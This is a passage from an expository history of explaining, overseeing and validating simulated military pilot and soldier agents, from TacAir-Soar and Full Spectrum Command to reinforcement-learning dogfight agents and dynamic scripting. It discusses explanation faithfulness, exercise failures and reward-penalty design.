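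Debrief could describe or explain 66 kinds of event in fights against one or two enemy aircraft. It had over 1,700 rules of its own, about as many as TacAir-Soar had at the start of 1995. By this crude measure, explaining the agent took roughly as much programming as building it. Johnson reports that the reserve pilots found the explanations extremely helpful for validating the agent and gaining confidence in it, but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the pilots found any faults thisway. Greater confidence is by itself weak evidence that the explanations helped, because a fluent explanation can also make people trust an agent that doesn't deserve it.

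### What Full Spectrum Command's soldiers could answer

The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" comes from work on a training game for infantry captains. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits it to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to the same paper and adds that the term became popular only after DARPA began its own programme on the subject.

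USC's Institute for Creative Technologies and Quicksilver Software developed the game, Full Spectrum Command. A captain commanded about 120 simulated soldiers in a virtual copy of Fort Benning's urban training site, where the soldiers in Goerger's experiment had also fought. The captain gave orders to platoons, and the software divided each order into smaller tasks. To clear a building, for example, one squad secured the perimeter and the others then attacked floor by floor, with teams of four soldiers clearing each room. A captain watching one soldier run across a street could easily lose track of which order had sent him there. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would blame the software for a defeat instead of looking for the mistake in their own plans.

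Their system did not rerun decisions. During a mission it logged five kinds of event: a soldier firing, the creation of a unit, a change to a unit, the assignment of a task and a change in a task's status. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of entries. In the after-action review, the software marked important moments on a timeline, such as casualties and the first contact with the enemy. The captain could move to any point, click on a friendly soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the soldier's platoon:

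- What is its mission?
- How much of the mission has it completed?
- How is it organised?
- How many soldiers does it have, and how many are dead or wounded?
- How much ammunition is left?

The software built each answer by filling in the blanks in a prewritten sentence with data from the log. An answer about the mission might be that 2nd platoon had to clear a building by securing its perimeter and then assaulting it. Because the menu was fixed, the software could always answer, but none of the five questions let the captain ask why something happened. The captain could learn that a squad's task had the status "waiting", but would have to work out the cause from the other answers and the replay.

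Early versions also answered questions about squads and teams. The developers removed these explanations because they wanted captains to focus on the platoons they commanded directly, and because the explanations exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Experts had disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine, and the developers had limited time, so the software divided some tasks in ways the Army would not. Van Lent and colleagues say someone watching the soldiers would not have noticed these differences.

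This is some of the best evidence that explanations can help with oversight, because they revealed faults that face validation would probably have missed. But the developers hid the explanations and left the behaviour unchanged. That may have been reasonable for a game meant to teach captains to command platoons, since a wrong explanation of squad tactics could have confused them. It would be a poor choice if someone wanted to accredit the agent for studying squad tactics, because the evaluator would need those explanations.

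The software also could not show why a step was necessary. Its instructions for clearing a building put securing the perimeter first but did not include the reason, which might be to stop defenders escaping or reinforcements arriving. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN. Van Lent and colleagues considered adding a reason to every task by hand, but thought this would be unwieldy because someone would have to revise the reason whenever a task changed.

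Nobody had yet established whether the explanations helped captains learn. In 2003 the Army Research Institute evaluated the game with soldiers on the Infantry Captains Career Course. Of these soldiers, 88% rated the game's fidelity as excellent or adequate, 60% thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The evaluation was not designed to test the explanations, and its results didn't cover them. Van Lent and colleagues planned to study them separately.

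### Connecting explanations to other simulations

The same institute then tried to build an explanation system that would work with more than one simulation. Core and colleagues describe versions for OneSAF, a tactical Army simulation, and for a negotiation exercise in which a captain must persuade a virtual doctor to move a clinic out of a dangerous area.

They argue that questioning an agent could reveal some faults much faster than watching it. Their example is a simulated rifleman who fails to check the rules of engagement before firing. The rules permit him to fire in most situations, so he usually looks correct. An observer would have to keep watching runs until the rifleman fired when he shouldn't. With a good explanation system, the observer could ask about a single shot and see whether the rifleman's reasoning included the check.

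The OneSAF version still fell short of this. In a sample conversation from Lane, Core and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, the user learns that an enemy soldier called Gligoric is dead, then goes back in time to question a Private Evans. Evans reports his position outside a room of the post office and the location of his target, so the user can infer that his team was probably involved in Gligoric's death. The system could not explain why Evans fired, and Lane and colleagues call "why" questions a significant technological challenge.

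How well the explanation system could answer questions depended on how the simulation's programmers had written the behaviour. Some simulations represent an action by its goal, preconditions and effects, and the explanation system can import these automatically. If the behaviour consists of rules, a person has to label their conditions first, because only some are reasons for acting. "Has ammunition" is a precondition for firing a weapon, but a condition that stops the same rule from running twice only controls how the program runs. If the behaviour is an ordinary program, someone has to write the whole description by hand.

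Suppose a fire team always throws a grenade before entering a room. If the program lists the throw only as the step before entering, the system can't explain why the team did it. An expert could add the purpose by hand, but if a programmer later changed the team's behaviour without updating the description, the soldiers would explain something they no longer did. Labels on rules can also go out of date, although a programmer editing a rule would at least see the label next to it.

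The virtual doctor could answer some "why" questions. In the sample negotiation, the captain admits that his unit is going to attack, and the doctor ends the conversation. The captain can then ask why the negotiation failed, and the doctor answers that he no longer trusted the captain. By asking further questions, the captain can learn that he lost the doctor's trust by committing to an action the doctor opposed. Hundreds of Soar rules controlled the doctor's side of the negotiation, but the developers wrote English explanations, by hand, only for the rules about trust.

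While building the explanations, the developers imported the model of physical actions, which included requirements such as having supplies to treat patients, and found bugs in it. An explanation system needs a logically coherent description of behaviour, so preparing that description can serve as a kind of static check. Core and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations with trainees, but planned to do so with the Army Research Institute.

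### Explaining an agent from outside

Soar Technology, which was bringing TacAir-Soar into military use, wanted explanations for many kinds of agent. In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) object that Debrief worked only with Soar and slowed down the agent it was explaining. Their alternative extended VISTA, a set of tools for displaying what an agent was doing. A separate program, the explanation agent, observed the original agent from outside and had no direct access to its decisions.

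The idea for VISTA's explanation agent came from REX, an expert-system project that *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes as combining a problem solver with a separate system for explaining it. The agent worked mainly from three sources. The behaviour trace supplied the pilot's perceptions and current goals. A file about the domain contained general facts, for example that a Sparrow is an air-to-air missile. A file about the pilot's design listed the pilot's goals and their preconditions, and recorded how the goals fitted together and why the developers had organised them that way.

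A user could pause a recorded flight and click on an enemy aircraft or one of the pilot's goals. For a goal, VISTA displayed its purpose, the preconditions that had led the pilot to pursue it, the alternatives, and why the pilot had not pursued them. The developers chose what to explain based partly on an earlier study of what users of the display wanted to know. They acknowledged that the design connected the explanations only indirectly to the pilot's internal workings.

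The VISTA study is the only one of these evaluations that compared people who had explanations with people who didn't. Six software testers and six knowledge engineers read a description of a correct intercept and then watched recordings of three flights in random order. The agent did everything correctly in one flight, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the intercept too early under its rules of engagement in the third. Half of each group used a display with VISTA's explanations, and the other half used a reduced display like an ordinary simulator's. Each combination of job and display therefore had only three people.

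Both groups did well when an error was visible in how the agent flew. Users of the explanation display described the agent's goals and decisions better, were more accurate about times and distances, and detected errors more consistently from one flight to another. The difference mattered most when the agent did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason. These errors were subtle or invisible from outside, but users who could see the agent's goals had a way to notice them.

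This result makes sense and is consistent with Full Spectrum Command, where the squad explanations had exposed doctrinal faults. But the study is too small to show how large the benefit is, and Taylor and colleagues report the results only in words. They also changed several things at once. Besides the agent's goals, the explanation display showed the enemy's range and bearing and a list of mission milestones, which the reduced display did not. Those additions could account for much of the improvement on times and distances. The study also cannot separate the effect of seeing the goals from the effect of being able to ask about them.

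No military experts were available to take part. A fighter pilot might have spotted the early intercept without help, or might have thought of a plausible tactical reason for it, as experts had done with other programming errors. The testers did about as well as the knowledge engineers, and Taylor and colleagues think this was mainly because the task was simple. All the participants had just read a description of the correct behaviour. With a large agent, an evaluator often has no such description and has to judge whether a goal is sensible.

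### Did the explanations match the real reasons?

MYCIN's explanations were roughly faithful by construction, meaning that the reasons it stated had to be the ones that produced its decision. This is much less true of the later military systems, though people often assume it of all rule-based agents.

Consider a simulated pilot with the same fault as Core's rifleman. Its rule for attacking is R1 from the earlier example of static checking: if the target is hostile and in range, commit to the attack. The developers' design also requires permission under the rules of engagement, but whoever wrote the rule left that condition out. On this flight the pilot does have permission, so the attack is legitimate and an expert watching it would approve. An evaluator then asks why the pilot attacked. If each system worked as intended, the answers would be roughly these:

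| Source of the explanation | Answer | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that fired, as in MYCIN | The target was hostile and in range | Yes, if the evaluator notices that permission is missing |
| Reruns of the decision, as in Debrief | The target was hostile and in range | Yes, in the same way |
| A log of tasks, as in Full Spectrum Command | The pilot's task was to attack the target | No |
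| A behaviour trace and a design file, as in VISTA | The target was hostile and in range, and the pilot had permission | No |

Debrief gets the right answer because it uses the pilot's actual rules. When it removes the permission, the pilot still attacks, so Debrief does not list permission as a reason. VISTA's answer is wrong, although everything in it is true of the situation. The trace shows that the pilot had permission, and the design file lists permission as a precondition, so the two sources agree. But neither shows that the pilot would have attacked without it.

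A reconstruction from outside can still reveal a fault when the agent's behaviour visibly departs from its design. If this pilot attacked without permission, an evaluator could see from the trace that a precondition had not held. The early intercept in the VISTA study was an error of this type. But the reconstruction is least reliable when an agent behaves correctly but has skipped a check, which is the situation where Core and colleagues most wanted explanations. Hand-written descriptions of behaviour, the last resort in their system, have the same weakness because they contain what their author believed the agent did.

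Differences between the files and the rules can also cause smaller errors. Taylor and colleagues' sample entry in the domain file gives the Sparrow a maximum range of 5 kilometres. If the pilot's rules used a different range, VISTA could explain the choice of missile with a number the pilot had never used.

Even MYCIN's explanations came only partly from what the program ran, namely its rules and the record of which ones had succeeded or failed. Other code decided when to try each rule, and the computer did not read that code to explain it. Scott and colleagues instead built their own knowledge of it into the routines that answered questions, so a programmer who changed one without the other could have made the answers wrong. A faithful answer could also be useless to a doctor, such as an answer that the question about alcoholism came first because of a rule's number.

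Van Lent and colleagues proposed a way to make explanations both faithful and informative. Developers would write down the basic principles of a subject, and a planning program would work out the agent's behaviour from them. In their example, the principles would include the reasons an unsecured perimeter is dangerous, and the program would derive the order of the steps from those reasons. It could then answer "why" questions by retracing the derivation, so the explanation would have to match the behaviour. Researchers had already tried something similar with expert systems, but Core and colleagues point out that those researchers could build the system they wanted to explain. In a military simulation, other people had usually built the agents already.

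## How were agents kept within limits during an exercise?

During a flight, the simulated cockpit restricted what a TacAir-Soar agent could do, and people directed the agent through its briefing and over the radio. The developers had copied these arrangements from real aviation to make the agents realistic, but the arrangements also kept the agents within limits.

### The cockpit as a boundary

The cockpit interface gave an agent only a pilot's information and controls. The agent could choose a heading or launch a missile, but it had no command for jumping to another place or destroying a target. Other software calculated the consequences of its actions. *DARPA STOW Synthetic Forces* (Feldmann and Muller) describes a separate program, the Ordnance Server, that calculated the path of every missile a fixed-wing aircraft launched in Synthetic Theater of War 1997. The software running the target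 then determined the damage. A faulty rule could therefore make an agent fire at the wrong moment but could not guarantee a hit.

These limits held whatever the rule base contained, so people could rely on them without reading the rules. But the simulated pilot's judgement still depended on those rules. Because a real pilot can shoot down a friendly aircraft, the limits allowed a simulated pilot to do so too.

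Tanks in the same exercise could not make that mistake with one another, because the simulation saved computing time by ignoring friendly objects when it worked out what a ground vehicle could see. The fact that tanks never fired on their own side therefore did not show how well their software told friend from enemy.

The software at the boundary could also be wrong. When the Navy later used TacAir-Soar to train air traffic controllers, the developers connected it to a more detailed flight model. Feldmann, Kollmorgen and Cavitt report in *BFTT AMN Application of STOW Technologies for Category 1 Naval Training* that in early tests, aircraft did not always carry out commands, and their speed and altitude swung up and down. The team wrote a small program that sent commands straight to the flight model, without the agent, and found errors such as wrong unit conversions. Someone who had only watched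 the agent fly the simulated aircraft might have blamed the agent's rules.

### Orders in the briefing and over the radio

An agent's briefing set its rules of engagement and commit criteria, such as how close an enemy had to come before the agent responded. These were mission parameters, stored as values that the rules in its program looked up, so an organiser could make a patrol more cautious by changing a number, without having a programmer change the rules. For the 1997 exercise, software semi-automatically converted the air tasking order, in which a headquarters assigns missions to its aircraft, into missions for the agents. A person then planned the details, as the staff of a real air wing would.

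Once an agent was in the air, a controller or another pilot could redirect it by radio. *Communication with Intelligent Agents*, by Nielsen, Koss and colleagues, reports that the agents recognised over 200 message templates, which were fixed phrases with blanks for details such as a call sign or a heading. People could speak the messages through speech-recognition software or assemble them from menus. The agents could not understand a partial message, or a paraphrase unless someone had written a template for it, so a controller who wanted to call off an attack would have needed to know the right phrase.

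The agents also followed military procedure for checking orders. An agent confirmed an order by replying "roger", and a sender who heard no reply repeated the message. If an agent wasn't sure who had given an order, it asked for a coded reply. At a demonstration in 1998, a human pilot leading a simulated wingman used the vocabulary loosely, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it asked him to authenticate the order and held its course until he gave the right code. The check protects an agent from an enemy's false orders, but it also delays genuine corrections, which could matter if the agent is about to fire.

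People monitoring an exercise could open a log of the messages an agent had sent and received. Agents also sent controllers status reports whenever a mission entered a new phase, and at regular intervals in between. For example, a patrol might report every five minutes how much longer it could stay and which weapons it had left.

### Flying with learning switched off

Debrief used Soar's learning mechanism to store new rules, but the developers switched that mechanism off for the agents that flew in exercises.

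An agent finished an exercise with the same rules it had started with, so its behaviour in earlier tests was still evidence of what it would do on the second day.

### Forty-eight hours in October 1997

DARPA planned Synthetic Theater of War 1997 as part of a larger exercise that US Atlantic Command sponsored to train the staff of a joint task force. The simulated battlefield covered 500 by 700 kilometres of south-west Asia. Dehncke and Brooks report in *Program Management of a Complex Simulation Program* that the programme behind it had a budget of more than $175 million over five years and involved about 50 teams of contractors.

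DARPA wanted simulated forces that did not need constant human monitoring. Before the exercise, Feldmann and Muller conceded that this goal "cannot be fully met" with the resources available. The plan put operators and role players between the simulation and the officers in training, partly to make up for the software's shortcomings.

The simulated pilots were supposed to need little of this help. Feldmann and Muller describe them as completely autonomous, so no operator had to manage them during a run, and Jones and colleagues report that the simulated pilots flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for the full 48 hours. Semi-automated aircraft would have needed many more people. A force of 100, for example, would need 25 operators if each could manage four aircraft.

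Autonomous pilots reduced the number of people needed by less than this suggests, because people still had to prepare the pilots' missions and sometimes redirect them. The number also depends on how often the agents need orders. The Navy's requirements for its air traffic controller trainer called for no more than three people to run 34 aircraft, and ideally 41, which is about 11 to 14 each. These were targets rather than measured results. The operators had to listen to each order a trainee gave and enter it for the aircraft, so they had far more to do than someone watching a patrol.

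These accounts come from people who built the agents or managed the work for DARPA. Nobody had formally evaluated the exercise's training value. Dehncke and Brooks call the demonstration successful, but Dehncke was managing the programme for DARPA when they wrote that. The 48-hour run is good evidence that the agents could operate on this scale, but it doesn't show whether the officers at headquarters learned more than they would have from a cheaper exercise.

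### What went wrong

Some failures began before take-off, when people mistyped mission data. An agent would follow a mistyped mission just as it would a correct one. Having an expert approve every rule would not have prevented this, because the error was in the numbers used by the rules. Someone could have caught such errors by checking the mission files for problems such as targets outside the battle area.

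Controllers also redirected aircraft and then forgot about them. A human pilot left circling would probably call to ask what to do next, but an agent would call only if someone had written a rule for it. The ability to redirect agents made the exercise more flexible, but controllers then had to keep track of the agents they had redirected.

In another failure, simulated Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft because the aircraft's identification signals had failed. Real aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded query, so that their own side's defences can recognise them. Different organisations had built the simulated pilots and the ground forces. Each could have passed its own tests, because the fault appeared only when the ground forces had to recognise the aircraft.

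The weapons server also crashed. Every missile launched from a fixed-wing aircraft depended on it, so a single crash could disarm all the pilots at once.

Oversight seems to have been weakest where the agents depended on other people and other programs, which is also where it had received the least attention. None of these faults was a bad tactical rule. Experts had spent years correcting how the agents flew an intercept, but they could not find a typing error or an unreliable server by commenting on tactics.

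The list may understate the tactical errors, though, because someone monitoring a large battle would notice a missing aircraft much more easily than a clumsy intercept.

### Flying beside human pilots

The agents got closer scrutiny in July 1998 during RoadRunner, a five-day training exercise at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Mesa, Arizona. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, say it was the first time the agents had flown as friendly forces close to people in simulators. Four human pilots flew F-16 simulators, and TacAir-Soar supplied more F-16s for the same formations. The agents flew over 200 sorties that week, and their main jobs were to attack air defences and bomb enemy airfields.

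On the first two days, the agents shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. They flew well, but they hurt the mission because they were too busy chasing enemy aircraft to reach their targets. If the escorts failed to keep the enemy away, the agents sent to destroy the air defences had to fight their way in, and the bombers behind them then faced defences that were still working. As the trainees improved, the agents could do their own jobs, and by the end of the week they almost always reached their targets.

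An observer could have approved each of these fights, since a pilot under attack has good reason to defend himself. The problem was visible only across the whole mission. It wasn't clearly a fault in the agents, because the same rules worked well once the escorts did their part. A commander who wanted the bombers to press on regardless would have had to say so in the briefing, and the agents would have needed rules for following that instruction.

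One trainee lost his flight leader, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and flew beside it for some distance until an exercise controller corrected him. Nielsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents were hard to tell from people. The evidence is weak because a lost pilot looking for an F-16 had little reason to study how this one flew. With the laboratory's detailed graphics, observers did see the agents make jerky, unnatural corrections that nobody had noticed on cruder displays.

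Experts at the exercise could inspect an agent's decisions while it flew, but found they needed more than a list of its raw inputs. The developers responded with the Situational Awareness Panel, which displayed the agent's picture of the situation next to its decisions. They had also linked rules to the manuals and interviews they came from, so an expert who questioned a decision could look up the source of the rule behind it.

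### Agents that tried to recover from failure

People can step in only when they notice a problem, so Soar Technology later tried to make the agents detect some problems themselves. In *Causal Models and Learning for Robust Human Behavior Models*, Nielsen, Beard and Lisse (2003) assume that any complex agent will meet situations its developers did not foresee. TacAir-Soar had about 8,000 rules by then. Their system, Recourse, checked whether the agent's actions were having the expected effect, such as a change of heading after an order to turn.

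Recourse contained a simple model of cause and effect in flight, which included the rule that accelerating increases speed. If an agent found that it was flying too slowly, it could work backwards from the problem to find an action that might help, try it and start a timer. If its speed recovered in time, the agent recorded a success for that action. Otherwise it recorded a failure and tried something else. The next time it had the same problem, it preferred the action with the best record.

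The developers switched Soar's learning on only for the moment it took to record each result. They had first tried leaving it on throughout a recovery, but it was hard to keep the agent from learning actions that had failed. The agent also learned some rules that were useless because their conditions included the signs of success, so they applied only after the problem had gone away.

To test Recourse, the developers deleted either 5 or 55 randomly chosen rules and ran simulated missions with and without it. In the first round, in 2001, before they added the causal model and the learning, Recourse cut the mission failure rate from 12.25% to 10% with five rules missing. With 55 missing, it raised the success rate by 5.25 percentage points, which the developers describe as a 6.9% improvement. If that figure is the relative drop in failures, as their figure for five rules is, about 76% of missions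 failed without Recourse.

This is almost exactly what one would expect if each missing rule had an independent chance of about 2.6% of ruining the mission:

1 − (1 − 0.026)^5 ≈ 12%  and  1 − (1 − 0.026)^55 ≈ 77%

Most rules did not affect whether a particular mission succeeded, so an agent could fly many test missions without anyone discovering that one of its rules was missing.

Most of the remaining failures were in mission planning or communications, for which Recourse had no checks. The developers added checks for both, along with the causal model for flight and the learning. In the 2003 tests, Recourse recovered from every failure in the areas it covered, and its overall effectiveness was four times higher. Most of this gain probably came from covering more areas, since the earlier version had already scored 98% to 100% in the areas it covered. Nielsen and colleagues, who report these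 figures, instead credit the causal model and the learning.

Deleting rules also tests only how the agent fails when it lacks knowledge, not how it fails when its information is wrong. The developers acknowledge that Recourse might not catch incorrect target coordinates, so it would not necessarily have helped with the mistyped missions of 1997. They add that low-flying aircraft might still crash into the ground, and that others might circle forever over an airfield that was out of action.

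Because agents learned from recoveries, two agents with identical rules could also come to behave differently after different flights. An evaluator could still see from the record of successes and failures why an agent preferred one action, but the record would contain only what the agent had checked. If diving repeatedly restored an aircraft's speed, the agent would count each dive as a success, even one that had brought the aircraft within range of enemy guns.

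## How do learned simulation agents differ from hand-written ones?

People wrote the rules behind almost everything TacAir-Soar did. Even Recourse learned from experience only which recovery actions to prefer. With a learned agent, developers instead design a scoring scheme or collect examples, and a training program works out the behaviour.

### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a simulation, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes so that it collects more. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent that learned in this way to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a fight at close range. In its simplest form, the aim of such training is:

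π* = arg max_π E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is a policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and E means the average over everything that may vary from one flight to the next. In words, training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward. The method that Pope and colleagues used works roughly like this:

1. The policy receives the situation as numbers and assigns probabilities to the possible actions. The agent usually takes a likely action but sometimes tries an unlikely one.
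2. The simulator sends back a reward and the new situation.
3. A second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each action. Training adjusts the critic's weights to bring its predictions closer to the rewards the agent actually gets.
4. Training then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions the critic rates highly become more likely.

Pope and colleagues also gave the policy a bonus for keeping several actions likely, so that it would not settle on one tactic too early.

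Agents in their simulator were rewarded for damaging the enemy. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of the agent's nose. The rate of damage at a distance of d feet was (3,000 − d) / 2,500 per second, falling from 1 at the near edge to 0 at the far edge. An untrained agent might never get an opponent into that cone, and would then have nothing to learn from, so the team added smaller rewards for getting into a good position. They based these rewards on expert knowledge of dogfighting, which programmers would put into a hand-written agent as instructions.

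*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) gives a reward simple enough to work out by hand. Its agents fight two against two at long range. For each pairing of an agent with an enemy, part of the score is the angle by which the enemy is pointing away from the agent, minus the angle by which the agent is pointing away from the enemy, with the result divided by 180. If the enemy is pointing 120 degrees away and the agent is 30 degrees off, this part of the score is (120 − 30) / 180 = 0.5. The team's score is the average over all four pairings, with an extra term for speed.

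A fighter pilot could criticise this formula much as they could criticise one of TacAir-Soar's rules. But the formula defines what counts as success, so the pilot would still have to find out what the agent does to achieve it. In early trials, Dantas and colleagues rewarded each aircraft separately, for example for getting closer to an opponent. The agents then pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered, although nobody had instructed them to. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of agents trained with the team reward recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. This was face validation, which has the weaknesses already described, and the fights took place at a constant altitude against opponents that did not adapt.

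An agent can also learn by copying people. Dantas and colleagues trained networks on 30 recordings of one pilot flying a pop-up attack, in which an aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives at a target on the ground. The best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's control movements on flights not used in training. When the researchers withheld speeds and accelerations, leaving only what the instruments showed directly, the figure fell to 67%. This kind of training needs no scoring formula, but it gives the agent no guidance about situations the pilot never encountered.

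### Where does "do not fire unless permitted" go?

In a rule-based pilot, this requirement is a condition in a rule. The faulty rule R1 from the earlier example lacked that condition, and a reviewer could find the omission by reading every rule that proposes an attack. A neural network has no such rule to read, so developers have to put the requirement somewhere else.

One way to discourage a learned agent from firing without permission is to subtract points from its reward for each unpermitted shot. Researchers already use similar penalties. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learning to engage an enemy loses 0.1 points for every shot and 5 for crashing or being destroyed. *BVR Sim* (2026) describes a simulator whose reward is a weighted sum of many terms, including penalties for launching missiles, and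 setting a term's weight to zero switches it off.

A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. Suppose an agent gains 5 points for destroying an enemy and loses 1 for firing without permission, and the shot has a 30% chance of hitting. On average, the agent gains 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 points by firing, so training will make the unpermitted shot more likely. If the penalty is raised to 2, the agent loses 0.5 points on average, but it gains again if the chance of hitting rises to 50%. Only a penalty above 5 would outweigh a certain kill. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets its boundary penalty this way, so that an agent that destroys two opponents and then flies out of the area should end up with a negative score. However, an agent can avoid a very large firing penalty by never firing.

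The penalty's effect also depends on the training scenarios. If the agent always has permission during training, the penalty never applies, so the agent doesn't learn to take permission into account. Like the pilot with R1, it would then act correctly until its first flight without permission. Developers would have to include many fights in which permission is missing, arrives late or is lost partway through an attack.

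Another program can also filter the agent's commands and block any launch without permission. People can write and read the filter, and it works whatever the network has learned, much as TacAir-Soar's cockpit interface worked whatever its rules contained. The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports an April 2026 test of safety rules on the X-62A, an experimental F-16. The rules were meant to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. A filter doesn't improve the agent's judgement, though, so an agent that has learned to ignore permission may keep manoeuvring for shots that the filter won't let it take.

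Developers can combine written and learned parts more closely. The aircraft in Dantas and colleagues' simulator follow a behaviour tree, a hand-written structure that sets which behaviour runs in which situation. The researchers replaced only the part for engaging the enemy with a learned policy. The written parts still handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base, and they can take over from the policy. The policy chooses only a heading and a speed, so a rule about firing would have to go elsewhere in the system. Dantas and colleagues say this arrangement kept the system inspectable. A reviewer can read in the tree when the policy takes control, but still can't read why the policy chooses a particular heading.

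### Written or learned, readable or opaque

It is easy to assume that a written agent must be readable and a learned one must be opaque. But whether people wrote the behaviour is a separate question from whether people can follow it, and all four combinations exist:

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Written** | A RAND-ABEL decision table | A very large rule base, for anyone except its developers |
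| **Learned** | A set of rules chosen by dynamic scripting | The neural networks in Pope and colleagues' agent |

Taylor and colleagues, developers at Soar Technology, wrote that the behaviour of agents with large rule bases was "inscrutable to non-developer users". They were presenting a tool to solve this problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it, but their claim fits what Davis found at RAND when he tried to review long series of if-then statements.

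Pope and colleagues' networks each have a single hidden layer of 12,288 neurons. Each input connects to every neuron in that layer, so one more instrument reading adds 12,288 weights, more than twice the number of rules in TacAir-Soar at its best-known size. No single weight corresponds to a condition such as "the target is hostile". Researchers can sometimes extract readable rules from a network, so a network need not be completely opaque.

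If TacAir-Soar makes a strange turn, a developer can find the rule responsible and perhaps ask the person who wrote it. A neural network would make the same turn because similar turns tended to bring in reward during training, so there is no author's reasoning to recover.

### Learning that leaves the rules readable

Dynamic scripting, a method from video games, learns which rules to use without changing the rules themselves. In *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning* (2014), Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues applied it to simulated fighters at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. They chose it because their colleagues' earlier work with neural networks had produced large models that were hard to understand and reuse.

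Each agent had 31 rules, each with a starting weight of 50. Before a fight, the program drew six rules at random, favoring those with higher weights, and added some default rules that every agent needed. After the fight, it adjusted the weights of the rules that had fired, raising them if the agent had done well and lowering them if it had done badly. An instructor could stop the learning at any point, read the rules and their weights, and edit the result by hand.

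Because the program only recombines rules, it preserves some of what experts have approved. If every rule that can launch a missile includes the permission condition, every combination that can launch one will include it too. But the agent can't discover a tactic that isn't already in the rules. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues point out in *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour* that the behaviour can only be as good or as bad as the knowledge the experts put in.

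Readable rules could still produce strange behaviour. In later tests, an aircraft that was attacking one enemy while under attack from another kept switching between attacking and defending, because small movements by its enemies triggered one rule and then the other. This may have been effective, but it did not look human. To prevent it, the researchers grouped the rules into states, such as "patrol" and "approach", only one of which could be active at a time. For each state, the program chose among alternative versions, such as a patrol between two points or around a triangle.

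### How instructors rated generated opponents

Toubman's doctoral thesis, *Calculated Moves* (2020), comes closest to directly comparing written and learned agents. Professionals had written four sets of behaviour for a group of four enemy fighters. Toubman split these into their states, added versions with small changes such as a turn in the opposite direction, and used dynamic scripting to assemble four new sets. The learning agents fought 40 simulated battles against one opposing formation and then 40 against another. They received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

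Sixteen serving Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot then fought both kinds of opponent in a simulator, without knowing which was which. Five weapons instructors watched recordings of the fights and rated the opponents from 1 to 5 on nine questions. Each instructor rated ten of the 33 recordings, because a trial run had shown that they could not rate all of them in the planned three hours.

Toubman wanted to know whether the two kinds of opponent were equally good, so a test that merely failed to find a difference would not have been enough, for the reason Campbell and Bolton gave. The study instead used equivalence testing. This starts by assuming that the two averages differ by at least some margin, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the data make a difference that large unlikely. The average ratings and margins were:

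| What the instructors rated | Written | Generated | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | 0.80 | equivalent |
| Forced them to change how they used missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | 0.94 | equivalent |
| Came close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | 1.00 | generated higher |
| Threatened the pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.80 | undecided |
| Reacted to the pilots' positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | 0.59 | equivalent |
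| Reacted to the reach of the pilots' weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.73 | generated higher |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | 0.70 | equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | 0.68 | equivalent |
| Tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | 0.60 | equivalent |

The generated opponents were equivalent to the hand-written ones on six questions. On two others, the instructors saw the generated opponents show more of the behaviour the question asked about. Toubman concludes that they were valid for training "to a moderate extent".

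Even this conclusion depends on generous margins. A difference of 0.94 is almost a whole point on a five-point scale, and an instructor might well care about it. Toubman calculated the margins from the ratings themselves, so more varied ratings produced wider margins, regardless of how large a difference would affect training. It would be more convincing to ask instructors beforehand what difference they would accept.

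The instructors agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect consistency). They found it hard to judge from the recordings whether the aircraft flew realistically. One said that some manoeuvres by the generated opponents would be interesting for training but were unrealistic, because they brought no obvious tactical advantage. Matching the professionals' opponents was also not a very high standard, since those averaged only 2.86 for intelligence.

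The study also can't show how a neural network would have done. Nearly everything the generated opponents did came from the professionals' own work, so it would have been surprising if the instructors had found them completely different. The study is better evidence that a program can rearrange expert knowledge without making it worse.

### From AlphaDogfight to real aircraft

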